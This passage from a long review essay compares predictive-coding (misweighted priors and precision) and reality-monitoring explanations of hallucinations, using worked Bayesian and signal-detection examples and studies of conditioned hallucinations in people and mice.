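Many findings about schizophrenia suggest the opposite fault, that the brain gives its predictions too little weight. Sterzer and colleagues call this the canonical predictive-coding account of psychosis, the state of delusions and hallucinations in which a person loses touch with reality. Most people who look into the hollow back of a mask see a face that bulges outwards, because a lifetime of seeing faces has given them a strong prior for that shape. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion. They also dampen self-caused sensations less than other people do, and they are worse at following a smoothly moving target but better at tracking its unpredictable changes of direction.

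Adams and his co-authors use the example of an oversensitive warning light in a car to explain how such a brain could develop delusions. The light keeps flashing, so the driver takes the car to a garage, where the mechanics find nothing wrong. When the light flashes again, the driver begins to suspect the garage, and then the guidebook that recommended it. Each step is reasonable for someone who trusts the light, but looks slightly paranoid to anyone who has never seen it.

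For hallucinations, the overtrusted signal would be inner speech. It produces some activity in the brain's hearing areas, which a healthy brain predicts and damps down. If the prediction is too weak, the formula gives this activity too much weight. Suppose the woman expects to hear nothing, and her inner speech produces a stray signal of 1 with a precision of 4. If her expectation of silence has a precision of 16, the estimate is 0.2. If the precision of that expectation falls to 1, the estimate rises to 0.8, and she hears a voice.

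A strong expectation of a voice and a weak expectation of silence can therefore both cause a hallucination. Making priors less precise would help in the first case and do harm in the second, so a theorist has to specify what a prior is about before calling it too strong or too weak. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) distinguishes experiments that supply the expectation from those that measure one people already hold. That difference may explain part of the conflict in the results.

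### Weak at one level, strong at another

Researchers usually reconcile the findings by proposing that priors can be weak at one level of the hierarchy and strong at another. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that weak low-level priors leave perception uncertain, and that the brain compensates by relying more on abstract beliefs, which amplify signals in the sensory areas. Corlett and colleagues similarly propose that the brain predicts the results of its own actions poorly, which creates prediction errors that strong higher-level priors explain away.

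Whether this works depends on details that a verbal description can hide. We can add a level to the running example, with a belief at the top that someone is speaking. This belief has a mean of 0.8 and a precision of 16. It predicts a sound, and the link between the belief and the sound has its own precision. The input is still silence.

| Link precision | Input precision | Estimate of the sound | Belief that someone is speaking |
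|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Weakening the link makes the false voice fainter, because even a strong belief has little influence through a weak link. The belief itself becomes slightly stronger, because the evidence of silence reaches it through the same link. The woman would be fairly sure that someone was speaking while hearing almost nothing, which is closer to a delusion than to a hallucination. The false sound returns only when the input precision falls too.

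This is the simplest possible hierarchy, but a much more complex simulation by Adams and colleagues behaved the same way. When they lowered the precision of their model's high-level predictions, it did not hallucinate until they lowered its sensory precision too. So if what a person hears corresponds to the lower level, weak low-level priors and strong high-level ones are not enough on their own to produce a hallucination. A weak link between the levels is enough if what the person hears corresponds to the upper level, because it shields the belief there from correction. Sterzer and his co-authors admit that it is hard to say where perception ends and conceptual thought begins, so it remains open which level corresponds to what a person hears.

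Every added level brings another adjustable precision, which makes the theory harder to test. A theorist can call a task low-level if it shows weak priors and high-level if it shows strong ones. Teufel and Fletcher (2016), in *The promises and pitfalls of applying computational models to neurological and psychiatric disorders*, point out that researchers have used the same Bayesian ideas to explain hallucinations by priors that are too strong, by priors that are too weak, and by a loop in which an expectation strengthens a signal and then counts the stronger signal as new evidence for itself. They write that a framework that can accommodate all of these "needs close scrutiny".

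Narrower versions can be falsified if the level and content of the prior, and the symptom, are specified in advance. Sterzer and colleagues propose one such hypothesis, that delusions go with weak low-level priors and hallucinations with strong high-level ones. They describe *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types of Prior Knowledge* (Davies, Teufel and Fletcher, 2017), in which healthy people used prior knowledge to make sense of ambiguous images. Participants prone to delusions relied less on knowledge of local detail, as the hypothesis predicts. Those prone to hallucinations relied more on knowledge of the whole scene, which also fits, but they relied more on knowledge of local detail too. If hallucinations were the brain's way of compensating for weak low-level priors, these participants should have relied on local detail less than normal.

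A more recent result is more favorable to the hierarchical view but not decisive. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026) found that psychosis-prone people relied more on explicit cues about what to expect, even when the sensory evidence was equally ambiguous for everyone. Their recent history also had an altered influence on what they perceived. The paper concludes that the effects do not lie on a single scale from weak priors to strong ones.

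The theory can also accommodate conflicting results by allowing the weight on priors to change over time. In *A computational account of the development and evolution of psychotic symptoms*, Powers, Angelos and colleagues (2024) propose that psychosis begins when overexcitable brain tissue adds noise to the sensory signal. This first produces delusions, as the brain tries to learn from meaningless errors. The brain gradually learns that its senses are unreliable and relies more on its priors, which makes it prone to hallucinations. Losing the sensory signal should also lead to hallucinations, but without the delusions. Powers and colleagues use this to explain why people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost their sight, hallucinate but are not usually deluded.

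Duhamel found that reliance on priors was unrelated to sensory noise, which seems to count against this sequence, though she and her co-authors allow that the brain might have adapted to some earlier, long-standing sensory problem. Measuring people only once cannot rule that out, but following people at risk for several years could. If strong priors regularly appeared before any sign of sensory noise, the proposal by Powers and colleagues would be wrong.

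Buck and colleagues show how to test two rival models within a single session. In one, the listener starts out biased towards hearing a signal and learns slowly. In the other, she has no initial bias but learns more from trials with a signal than from trials without one. Both models reproduce the known pattern of confident false reports, but they make opposite predictions about how confidence should change over a block of trials when signals become more or less common. An experiment could therefore rule out at least one of them.

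### The wallpaper behind one's head

Gershman's wallpaper example would still be a problem for a version that passed all these tests. The woman in that example is certain that the pattern continues behind her head, where her eyes give her no information. When input precision is zero, the formula gives the prediction error no weight, so the estimate equals the prior and keeps all of its confidence. If overweighted expectation were enough to produce a hallucination, she should vividly hallucinate the wall behind her, and everyone else should constantly hallucinate what is behind them.

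At the edge of her vision the input is poor but not absent, and she does seem to see the pattern there. The formula does not capture the difference between seeing the wallpaper and merely believing it is there. As the input precision falls from a small number to zero, the estimate moves smoothly towards the prior, and nothing marks the point where seeing ends and mere belief begins. Michel makes the same point about time, since a person can confidently expect to see a dog without yet seeing one.

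A defender of predictive processing can answer that the belief about the wall behind her exists only at a high level. The lower visual areas represent positions in the visual field, which doesn't include the space behind her head. In the two-level example, she has the belief but no estimate of the sensation for it to alter. This reply has some independent support, because the brain-imaging studies that Sterzer and colleagues review suggest that the predictions reaching sensory areas are specific about place and time. On this reply, a strong expectation causes a hallucination only when it changes the representation in those lower areas.

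The reply explains the wall behind her better than an imagined picture on the wall in front of her. Mental imagery reaches the early visual areas, yet healthy people don't mistake it for sight, so something besides the level of the representation must make an experience feel perceived. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest it could be sensory precision. A hallucinated voice might get its "out-loud" quality from sensory signals with too much precision, while low precision at an intermediate level lets a high-level belief determine what the voice says. Ordinary imagery would then feel unreal because its sensory precision is low.

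Their simulations did not test this suggestion, which requires much more than an overweighted expectation. One precision has to be too high and another too low in the same brain, and the feeling of reality has to depend on the one that is too high. Sofiia Rappe, who supports predictive processing, argues in a doctoral thesis on the subject that misweighting is not enough and that a predictive brain must also monitor whether its experiences have an internal or an external source, though even this monitoring does not fully account for the sense that what we perceive is real.

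## Are these two causes, or one cause described twice?

If a predictive brain also needs a monitor, as Rappe argues, the two accounts may not be rivals. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* describes how researchers who had attributed hallucinations to failed monitoring came to attribute them to expectation instead. They may have found a different cause, or only a deeper description of the same one.

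### Monitoring as a product of prediction

Reality monitoring is a task, and precision weighting could be how the brain does it. In *Counterfactual cognition and psychosis*, Rappe and Wilkinson describe a version of this idea that they credit to Griffin and Fletcher. If the brain's normally precise predictions of its own inner speech fail, the speech causes as much prediction error as a stranger's voice would, and the person hears it as a stranger's. On this account, misjudged precision causes the failure of reality monitoring, so the two don't compete as explanations of the voice.

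*Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* (Wilkinson, 2014) applies the same idea to memory. When a woman remembers her father shouting at her, her brain activates a prediction of his voice, although nothing in the room matches it. Normally the brain turns down the weight on the prediction error, so it can keep the prediction without taking it for a fact. If the weight stays too high, the brain has to explain the error, and it does so with the hypothesis that she is hearing a voice. On this account, she does not first have an experience of remembering and then mislabel it. Wilkinson points out that some people recognise their voices as exact replays of the past (12% in one study he cites) and still hear them as voices, which cannot be explained by forgetting where the words came from.

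This puts monitoring inside predictive processing without reducing it to overweighted expectations, because Wilkinson attributes hallucinations to too much weight on prediction error, while the strong-prior theory attributes them to too little. But in the silent-room example, a heavier weight on the error brought the estimate closer to silence, so it ought to silence a remembered voice rather than make it audible. Wilkinson's explanation works better for inner speech, which produces activity in the hearing areas that the brain can interpret as a voice.

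Rappe and Wilkinson keep the monitor but have it distinguish factual hypotheses from counterfactual ones. They argue that a healthy brain constantly produces hypotheses about things that are not the case, such as what would happen if one bit into an apple. To explore such a hypothesis, the brain temporarily gives it the weights it would have if it were true, so the brain must keep track of which parts of its model describe the actual world. In at least some hallucinations, they suggest, the brain mistakes a counterfactual hypothesis for a factual one. This differs from mistaking an inner source for an outer one, because the brain builds even accurate perceptions largely by itself, from sparse and noisy input, while a scene in virtual reality comes from outside and still does not feel quite real.

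Rappe and Wilkinson add to precision accounts the idea that a brain can lose track of a counterfactual. The main attraction of this idea is that the fault can be local. A general bias towards expectation should affect beliefs and visual illusions as well as voices, whereas a brain could lose track of one counterfactual and handle the rest normally. That would explain why hallucinations and delusions often occur separately. But precision can also be wrong at just one level or for one kind of content, so this pattern is only weak evidence for a monitor. Rappe and Wilkinson deliberately leave the tracking mechanism unspecified, and it could use precision too.

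### Where the accounts part

To estimate precision, the brain has to judge how reliable its own signals are. It can't tell this from a faint sound alone, so it has to use other clues. Wilkinson calls the result a second-order prediction, because a brain can be wrong about how ambiguous a room is as well as about what is in it. Michel's monitor needs much the same information, because it also has to estimate the noise.

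*Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (Fleming, 2020) uses a thought experiment that shows how close reality monitoring and precision weighting can be. A woman in a dark room is told that there may have been a faint flash of light. The experimenter makes the activity in her early visual areas identical whether her eyes are open or closed. If her eyes are closed, she can be sure she saw nothing, because she knows that closed eyes supply no precise visual input. Her belief about precision changes her verdict even though the visual activity is the same. If she wrongly believed her eyes were open, she might report a flash, and we could fairly call this either a misjudgment of precision or a failure of monitoring.

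In the precision account, a wrong judgement changes the content itself, whereas in the reality-monitoring account, a wrong judgement by a dedicated monitor changes only how the rest of the brain uses that content.

Two women could report the same voice while one had ordinary inner speech in her hearing areas and the other had something much closer to the response to a real voice. The first woman would be cured if her inner speech were correctly labeled as her own. The second would still have a wrong estimate of the sounds in the room, and at best would learn to disbelieve it. She might also respond too weakly when somebody really did speak. These different predictions are the best reason to think that the accounts describe different causes.

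### A monitor that is also a level of inference

Fleming's higher-order state space model is a hybrid of the two. It adds one variable to the top of a predictive hierarchy, and that variable represents only whether anything is present, not what it is. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review, describes the addition as part of the brain's own model of the world, one order above the variable that tracks content. The model infers presence by the same rule that it uses for everything else:

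$$P(A \mid x) \propto P(A)\sum_{W} P(W \mid A)\,P(x \mid W)$$

Here $x$ is the sensory input, $W$ is the perceptual state (for example, a pattern tilted left, a pattern tilted right, or nothing), and $A$ is presence or absence. The sum adds up how well the input fits each perceptual state that $A$ allows. Presence allows many such states, but absence allows only one, because failing to see a circle is much like failing to see a square.

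Suppose the brain has one detector for left tilt and one for right tilt. In one of Fleming's simulations, both average 0.5 when nothing is there, a tilted pattern raises the matching detector's average to 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the input is 1.0 on the left detector and 0.5 on the right, the formula gives these probabilities for two values of the prior on presence.

| Prior probability that something is there | Left tilt | Right tilt | Nothing | Likelier verdict |
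|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | 17% | 55% | Absent |
| 80% | 47% | 29% | 24% | Present |

The higher prior is both an overstrong expectation and a biased monitor, because it belongs to the variable that decides between presence and absence. It makes the model assign a much higher probability to a left tilt, which changes the perceptual level, but left remains 1.65 times as likely as right in both rows. Theorists who called this a failed monitor and theorists who called it a strong prior would disagree only about wording.

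The same model can also have a purely monitoring fault. If its threshold for reporting "present" were 40% instead of 50%, it would report "present" in the top row, where the probability of presence is 45%, even though every number in that row stayed the same. The two accounts therefore still differ when the monitor is treated as a level of inference, but a theorist has to specify which setting of the monitor has changed.

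Fleming predicts that silencing the top variable could stop people from reporting that they saw something without making them worse at telling left from right, much as in blindsight. He also warns that a null result would prove little, because the frontal and parietal areas that may encode the variable are flexible enough for one to take over from another. The model separates presence from absence and was not built to explain hallucinations. Someone who vividly imagines a pattern has something present in mind without taking it to be real, so a full theory of reality monitoring would need the top level to separate real from imagined as well.

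### The same answer from a prior and from a criterion

Most experiments record only what a person or a machine reports, and reports often cannot separate the two causes. Suppose a system reports "present" when the evidence plus the prior exceeds a criterion $c$:

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{present})}{p(x \mid \text{absent})} + \log\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} > c$$

The left-hand term is the log likelihood ratio, which is positive if the input fits presence better and negative if it fits absence better. The other term is the log prior odds, which is zero when presence and absence are equally likely a priori. If the log likelihood ratio is −1, the prior odds are even and the criterion is 0, the total is −1, which is below the criterion, so the system correctly reports "absent".

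If we add 2 to the log prior odds, presence becomes about seven times as likely as absence before any input arrives. The total rises to 1, and the system reports "present". If we instead keep the even odds and lower the criterion to −2, the total stays at −1 but exceeds the criterion, so the system also reports "present". For any given input, the answer depends only on the difference between the criterion and the log prior odds, so the two altered systems always give the same answer.

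If the decision is a little noisy, the answers become percentages, which an experimenter can plot against the strength of the evidence. The figures below assume a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve.

| System | Evidence −3 | Evidence −1 | Evidence 1 | Evidence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Log prior odds raised by 2 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Criterion lowered by 2 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
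| Evidence given half its proper weight | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% |

Halving the weight of the evidence flattens the curve, so varying the evidence can reveal a changed sensory weight. Changing the prior and changing the criterion both shift the curve sideways by the same distance, without changing its slope.

Even the slope does not always distinguish the two causes. Doubling the noise in the monitor's comparison would flatten the curve in exactly the same way as halving the weight. And if all of the noise is in the input, halving the weight halves both the signal and the noise, so the answers do not change at all when the prior odds are even and the criterion is 0.

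An experimenter could instead vary how often a signal occurs. A system that overweights its prior should overreact when signals become more common. But a monitor can also overreact, by lowering its criterion too far.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues show how easily this ambiguity misleads researchers in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers judging whether a line was long or short in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrow tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. They changed the perceived length but kept the criterion for answering "long" at six centimetres. The standard analysis still found a change in bias and none in sensitivity, which many researchers would take as proof that the tails had affected only the observers' decisions.

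Real data can be just as misleading. Two beeps can make a single flash of light look like two flashes. Witt and colleagues analyzed published results on this illusion and found that sensitivity was about the same with one beep as with two, but the measured bias differed greatly. Other kinds of experiments suggest that people really see the extra flash.

This complicates a proposal by Dijkstra and colleagues for telling the two levels apart. They suggest that first-order faults might reduce how well people discriminate stimuli, while faults in the monitor might reduce how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. But a percept can go wrong without any loss of discrimination, and confidence may still track accuracy, at least in relative terms, when the monitor's criterion has shifted.

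### Looking past the answer

The two altered systems do differ internally. In the example, evidence of −1 with even prior odds implies a 27% probability that something is there. Raising the prior lifts that probability to 73%, while lowering the criterion leaves it at 27% and changes only how the system responds to it. If a system could report the probability faithfully, its report would distinguish the two changes.

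People's confidence is one possible substitute, and some researchers have proposed that a change in perception must also shift the point at which people are least confident. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested this with a task that leaves nothing to misperceive. Participants read a number and judged whether it came from a set averaging 120 or one averaging 140. Before each number, a cue told them which set was more likely, or which would earn more points. In the experiment that used only cues about likelihood, people were least confident at about 112 when the cue favoured one set and at about 136 when it favoured the other. Cues about points also tended to shift the point of least confidence, though less.

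Chen and Rahnev tested another supposed sign of altered perception, from a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. Some researchers interpret a starting point closer to one boundary as a change in decision, and faster build-up towards it as a change in perception. Both kinds of cue produced both effects. An expectation can therefore produce all the supposed signs of altered perception even when the participant is reading clear digits.

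Confidence may also fail in the opposite direction. The title of a conference abstract, *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, suggests that people leave the prior out when they judge how sure they are. If so, a changed prior could shift their answers without changing their confidence, and would then look like a changed criterion.

A more direct method is to have people reproduce what they saw. Chen and Rahnev describe an experiment by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues in which participants redrew a line. The arrow tails of the Müller-Lyer illusion changed the length they drew, but cues about likelihood and reward did not. Another method is to give the cue after the stimulus has gone, so that it can affect the decision but not the original percept. Neither method works for everything, because a person cannot easily redraw a hallucinated conversation, and nobody can add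 the arrow tails after the line has disappeared.

These methods assume that the system contains a prior. But a person who has practised a task may have learned only which response works best. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested this by switching between combinations of priors and penalties that call for the same responses. If people represent the prior and the penalties separately, the switch should disturb their behaviour until they learn the new combination, but if they have learned only the responses, it should make no difference. The results supported separate representations when people judged time intervals, but not when they adapted their movements to rotated visual feedback. A "wrong prior" may therefore be part of the system in one task and only a convenient description of its behaviour in another.

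### When the monitor changes what it monitors

So far we have assumed that the monitor only reads the first-order state. If its outputs also change that state, the two accounts become harder to distinguish over time.

Dijkstra and colleagues cite two studies in which confidence in a perceptual decision biased later sensory processing towards that decision. They also suggest that feedback could explain the Perky effect, in which people imagining an object fail to notice a faint picture of it. In their account, believing that one is imagining might weaken the signal. Neither the two studies nor the Perky effect shows directly that judgements about reality feed back in this way. The Perky effect also seems hard to reconcile with Dijkstra and Fleming's own experiment, where imagining a pattern made people more likely to call it real.

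A toy version of the loop shows what feedback would do to the contrast between the accounts. Let the signal have strength $s$ and let the monitor have criterion $c$. On each cycle, the monitor strengthens a signal above its criterion and weakens one below it, by half the distance between them:

$$s_{\text{next}} = s + 0.5\,(s - c)$$

The signal cannot fall below zero.

| System | Criterion | Signal at the start | After four cycles | After four cycles with no feedback |
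|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Biased monitor | 1 | 1.2 | 2.01 | 1.2 |
| Signal too strong | 2 | 2.2 | 3.01 | 2.2 |

At the start, the biased monitor receives the same signal as the healthy one, as the monitoring account requires. Four cycles later the signal has grown to 2.01, enough to pass even the healthy monitor's criterion of 2. A researcher who looked only then would find an abnormal signal and might conclude that the monitor was fine. Replacing the biased monitor with a healthy one at that point would not stop the hallucination.

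Measuring early would help, because a monitor cannot amplify a signal it hasn't yet received, whereas an expectation can affect the first-order state from the beginning, or even before the input arrives. But the measurement has to come before the first round of feedback, and in a person who has heard voices for years, the monitor's past mistakes may already have changed what the brain expects. In a language model, part of the feedback loop runs through the output, since each word the model writes becomes input for the next. A researcher would have to examine the model's hidden states before the false answer begins, because afterwards its input includes its own mistake.

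Cutting the feedback would also restore the contrast, as the last column shows, but the cut has to be selective because predictions also travel down the hierarchy. If blocking every descending signal stopped a hallucination, the result would fit either account, since the monitor could no longer amplify the hallucination and the expectation could no longer reach the senses. The two kinds of signal may share pathways in a brain, but in an artificial network a researcher can at least try to remove one and keep the other.

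### What it takes for the two to be rivals

Failed monitoring and misweighted precision are distinct hypotheses about a system only if the part that holds its verdict can change while the part that holds its content stays the same, at least until any feedback arrives. The two parts need not be in different places, and both may work by Bayesian inference.

The precision account also requires that expectation change the content, for instance by making the response to silence more like the response to a voice. If expectation only makes the system readier to answer "yes", it has the same effect as a lower criterion. The monitoring account needs a definition of the monitor's verdict that is independent of the answer the verdict is meant to explain, including what information the monitor uses and which later steps depend on the verdict. Otherwise "the monitor failed" means only that the output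 was wrong.

Both faults can occur together, and misjudged precision can cause an otherwise normal monitor to make errors. Such a case has more than one cause, so it is useful to ask how much of the hallucination would remain if a researcher corrected each fault alone. Some systems, though, may have no monitor and turn their estimate straight into an answer. Monitoring failure can't explain their hallucinations, though they can still have bad priors or badly weighted evidence.

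## What does research on human and animal hallucinations show?

Psychologists cannot switch off a person's reality monitoring, so they mostly infer its failures from answers in listening and memory tasks. In a typical listening task, volunteers hear bursts of noise, some containing a faint tone or voice, and say after each burst whether one was present. A false alarm, a report of a sound that the experimenter did not play, serves as a small laboratory version of a hallucination.

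### Sensitivity, bias and confidence

A high rate of false alarms can come from low sensitivity or from a bias towards saying "yes". Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as $d'$ and bias as $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of real sounds that she reports, $F$ is her false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

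| Listener | Real sounds reported | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Quick to say "yes" | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Less sensitive | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

Researchers call $c$ the criterion, but either a stronger prior or a lower criterion can reduce it, so a drop in $c$ does not show which one changed.

Metacognitive sensitivity, or meta-$d'$, measures how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. It is the $d'$ she would need to produce her confidence ratings if they made full use of the evidence behind her answers. If her $d'$ and meta-$d'$ are both 1, her ratings use all of that evidence. If her $d'$ is 1 but her meta-$d'$ is only 0.5, she hears just as well but is worse at knowing when she is right.

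Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming's proposal for telling the two levels apart amounts to comparing $d'$ with meta-$d'$. A fault in the first-order state should lower both measures, while a noisy monitor should lower only meta-$d'$. However, a shifted criterion or an overweighted prior could leave both unchanged. The proposal also assumes that the same process judges confidence and labels signals as real.

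### Tones that nobody played

In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) taught 59 people to expect a tone whenever a checkerboard appeared. The participants formed four groups of 14 or 15: patients with psychosis who heard voices, patients with psychosis who did not, people without a diagnosis who heard voices every day, and people with neither a diagnosis nor voices. Early in the session, the checkerboard usually came with a barely audible tone. Later it came more and more often with a fainter tone or none.

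All four groups sometimes reported tones that were not there, called conditioned hallucinations. Voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, reported more of them and were more confident about them. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or very faint, which fits the idea that a prior matters most when the evidence is weak. A noisy monitor with a low criterion would also raise false alarms without raising reports of louder tones, and the voice-hearers did have a lower $d'$ and a more liberal $c$. But their meta-$d'$ did not differ significantly from that of the other groups, which is only weak evidence against a noisy monitor because each group was small.

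Powers and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on a computational model that estimates, from a person's answers, how much weight she gives her prior relative to the sound. The estimated weight was higher in voice-hearers. Decision noise, which sets how randomly the model turns beliefs into answers, did not differ between groups, so the researchers concluded that the difference lay in perception. But a listener who was merely readier to say "yes" would not answer more randomly, and her answers could easily have raised the model's estimate of the weight she gives her prior.

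Powers and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. Areas that respond to real tones were more active when people reported a nonexistent tone than when they correctly reported none, which the researchers take as a sign of real perception. A criterion could also produce that difference. Suppose activity on silent trials varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the listener says "yes" whenever it exceeds 1. Average activity will be about 1.5 on the trials where she says "yes" and −0.3 on the others, because her answers sort the trials by activity. Averaging over all the silent trials and comparing voice-hearers with other people would be more informative. An overweighted expectation of a tone should raise that average, while a lower criterion should not change it.

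Later studies support the behavioural result. People at high clinical risk of psychosis also have more conditioned hallucinations, according to the review *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered version online with 447 people, pairing the tone with pictures of spiders or flowers. Hallucination-prone participants again reported hearing absent tones more often and gave more weight to their priors, but the effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in proneness was associated with an increase of about an eighth of a standard deviation in the weight given to priors.

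The same experiment shows how one set of answers can support both descriptions. Among people who saw spiders, those with a stronger phobia tended to report hearing more absent tones early in the session and fewer towards the end. When Martin and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, they found a change in $c$ but not in $d'$. When they fitted the computational model to the same answers, they found the change in people's beliefs about how pictures and tones went together. They argue against a purely decisional explanation, partly because the model's decision settings did not change, but the setting in question was again noise.

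### Confident mistakes in mice

Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, designed a listening task for mice. A mouse pokes its nose into one of several ports to report whether it heard a sound in noise, and gets water if it is right. According to WashU Medicine, the researchers measured the mouse's confidence by how long it would wait for the water. They counted only confident false alarms as hallucination-like. Vice's *Scientists created a video game that makes people hear sounds* reports that they trained dozens of mice and gave 220 people a similar game. People who had more confident false alarms also reported more hallucinations in their own lives.

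As expected, ketamine, which can cause psychosis-like experiences in people, made the errors more frequent in mice, and the antipsychotic haloperidol abolished them, according to Schmack's summary in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*, the proceedings of a medical workshop. Dopamine levels in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning and reward, rose before the hallucination-like percepts. Buck and colleagues add that stimulating dopamine there has been shown to help cause these percepts. This makes the evidence stronger than a correlation in people.

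Adam Kepecs, one of the researchers, thinks higher dopamine makes an animal rely more on its prior beliefs. But dopamine carries information about reward as well as sensation. Buck and colleagues point out that excess dopamine could distort either what the animal expects to hear or how much it expects to gain by answering "yes". An animal affected in the second way would have normal hearing but a lower criterion for answering "yes".

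Confidence helps somewhat to distinguish a strong prior from a lowered criterion. If the mouse had only lowered its criterion, many of its extra false alarms should come with weak evidence and little confidence, so it should soon give up waiting for the reward. A strong prior would make it confident and so willing to wait longer. Long waits after false alarms therefore favour the prior, provided that waiting time reflects how likely the mouse thinks the sound was, since a mouse might also wait because it expected a reward for other reasons.

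Buck and his co-authors propose a task that would address this by varying separately how often a sound occurs and how often "yes" earns a bonus. Most existing tasks reward only accuracy, if they reward anything, so an expectation of a sound is hard to distinguish from an expectation of a reward. In simulations, they could recover their models' parameters much better from the new task than from a standard one. The task could distinguish an expectation of a sound from a preference for saying "yes", but perhaps not from a monitor whose criterion is low for reasons unrelated to reward.

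### Whose expectation is it?

Asking people *which* word they heard avoids part of the problem, because a general readiness to say "yes" does not favour one word over another. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* used both kinds of question. In its first experiment, 92 people judged whether distorted sounds contained a word. The more hallucination-prone half were worse at telling distorted words from meaningless sounds at the clearest level ($d'$ of 1.57 against 1.88). They were also readier to report a word, which could come from a prior, a criterion or both.

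In the second experiment, which included 98 people in the analysis, each trial began with a very distorted word. Participants either read a suggestion for what the word might be or typed their own guess, then heard five increasingly clear recordings. The experimenters wanted both kinds of prior to be right about half the time, but people guessed correctly only about 6% of the time. So on half of the guessing trials, the computer switched the recordings to the word the participant had typed.

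Hallucination-prone people held on longer to their own wrong guesses and made less use of correct suggestions from outside. If they gave too much weight to every prior, they should also have relied more on the suggestions. The researchers propose that such people overestimate the precision of predictions from within and underestimate the precision of those from outside.

The result could also arise because typing a guess commits a person to it in a way that reading a suggestion does not, or because some people are slower to change an answer. Someone who misremembered her own guess as a word she had heard would also cling to it, and that would be a failure of reality monitoring. Asking participants afterwards which words they had heard and which they had only guessed would help test this explanation.

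Earlier experiments in which researchers supplied the expectations gave mixed results. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* reports three experiments in which a total of 219 people tried to detect speech in distorted recordings before and after hearing the undistorted originals. Hearing the originals improved detection, but not more so for hallucination-prone people. In the first experiment, the correlation between proneness and improvement in $d'$ was 0.02, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no relationship by about five to one.

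In a fourth experiment in the same paper, 134 people took part without being told about the hidden speech. This time the hallucination-prone participants were more likely to notice it, and they also remembered more of the hidden words. A low criterion might lead someone to claim that she heard speech, but it would not help her identify the words. Their better recall is therefore better evidence of a difference in perception than a false alarm is, although the speech they heard was real.

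An experiment with pictures gave stronger evidence for an effect of supplied knowledge. Davies, Teufel and Fletcher asked 38 people whether a dot lay on a figure hidden in a black-and-white image, before and after showing them the original photograph. The photograph raised $d'$ more in hallucination-prone people, and proneness was unrelated to any change in how much evidence they needed before answering. A shifted criterion cannot explain a higher $d'$. But the effect survived correction for the number of tests only when the analysis also accounted for delusion-proneness. The knowledge was also correct, and using it to locate a real figure is different from seeing a person who is not there.

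### Mistaking imagined words for heard ones

Researchers usually test monitoring with a memory task in which people hear some words, imagine hearing others, and later say which were which. *Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022) combined 44 studies of monitoring, with 1,566 patients and 1,175 healthy people. Patients with psychosis did worse overall, by about 0.46 standard deviations.

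The comparison between patients with and without hallucinations matters more, because it holds the diagnosis roughly constant. Patients who hallucinated were more likely to attribute material they had produced themselves to an outside source, with a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, and they also made more errors about imagined material. Bentall's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but unusually vivid imagery combined with normal reality monitoring would also produce it, and counting errors cannot show which of the two a patient has.

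*Reality monitoring across disorders of reality* (2026) finds robust evidence of impaired reality monitoring in clinical psychosis, but mixed evidence in milder or non-clinical cases. It also reports poorer reality monitoring in people with more dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or the world), based on four studies with 482 participants. The impairment may therefore not be specific to hallucinations.

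In the largest single test, a preregistered study of 1,394 people from the general population at 11 sites and online, participants who reported more hallucinatory experiences were no more likely to remember imagined words as heard (Moseley, Aleman and colleagues, 2021, *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*). They did have more false alarms when listening for speech in noise. The Psychologist notes that only the 594 people who came to a laboratory completed that task.

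The false-alarm rate cannot show whether expectation or failed monitoring is responsible. Moseley and colleagues chose the listening task as a measure of top-down processing, but decades earlier Bentall and Slade had used the same kind of task as evidence for failed reality monitoring. The memory result is more informative because it counts against the idea that poor source memory causes mild hallucinatory experiences. It is weaker evidence against a failure of monitoring in the moment, since a person could misjudge a voice while hearing it and still be good at remembering which words she had imagined a few minutes earlier.

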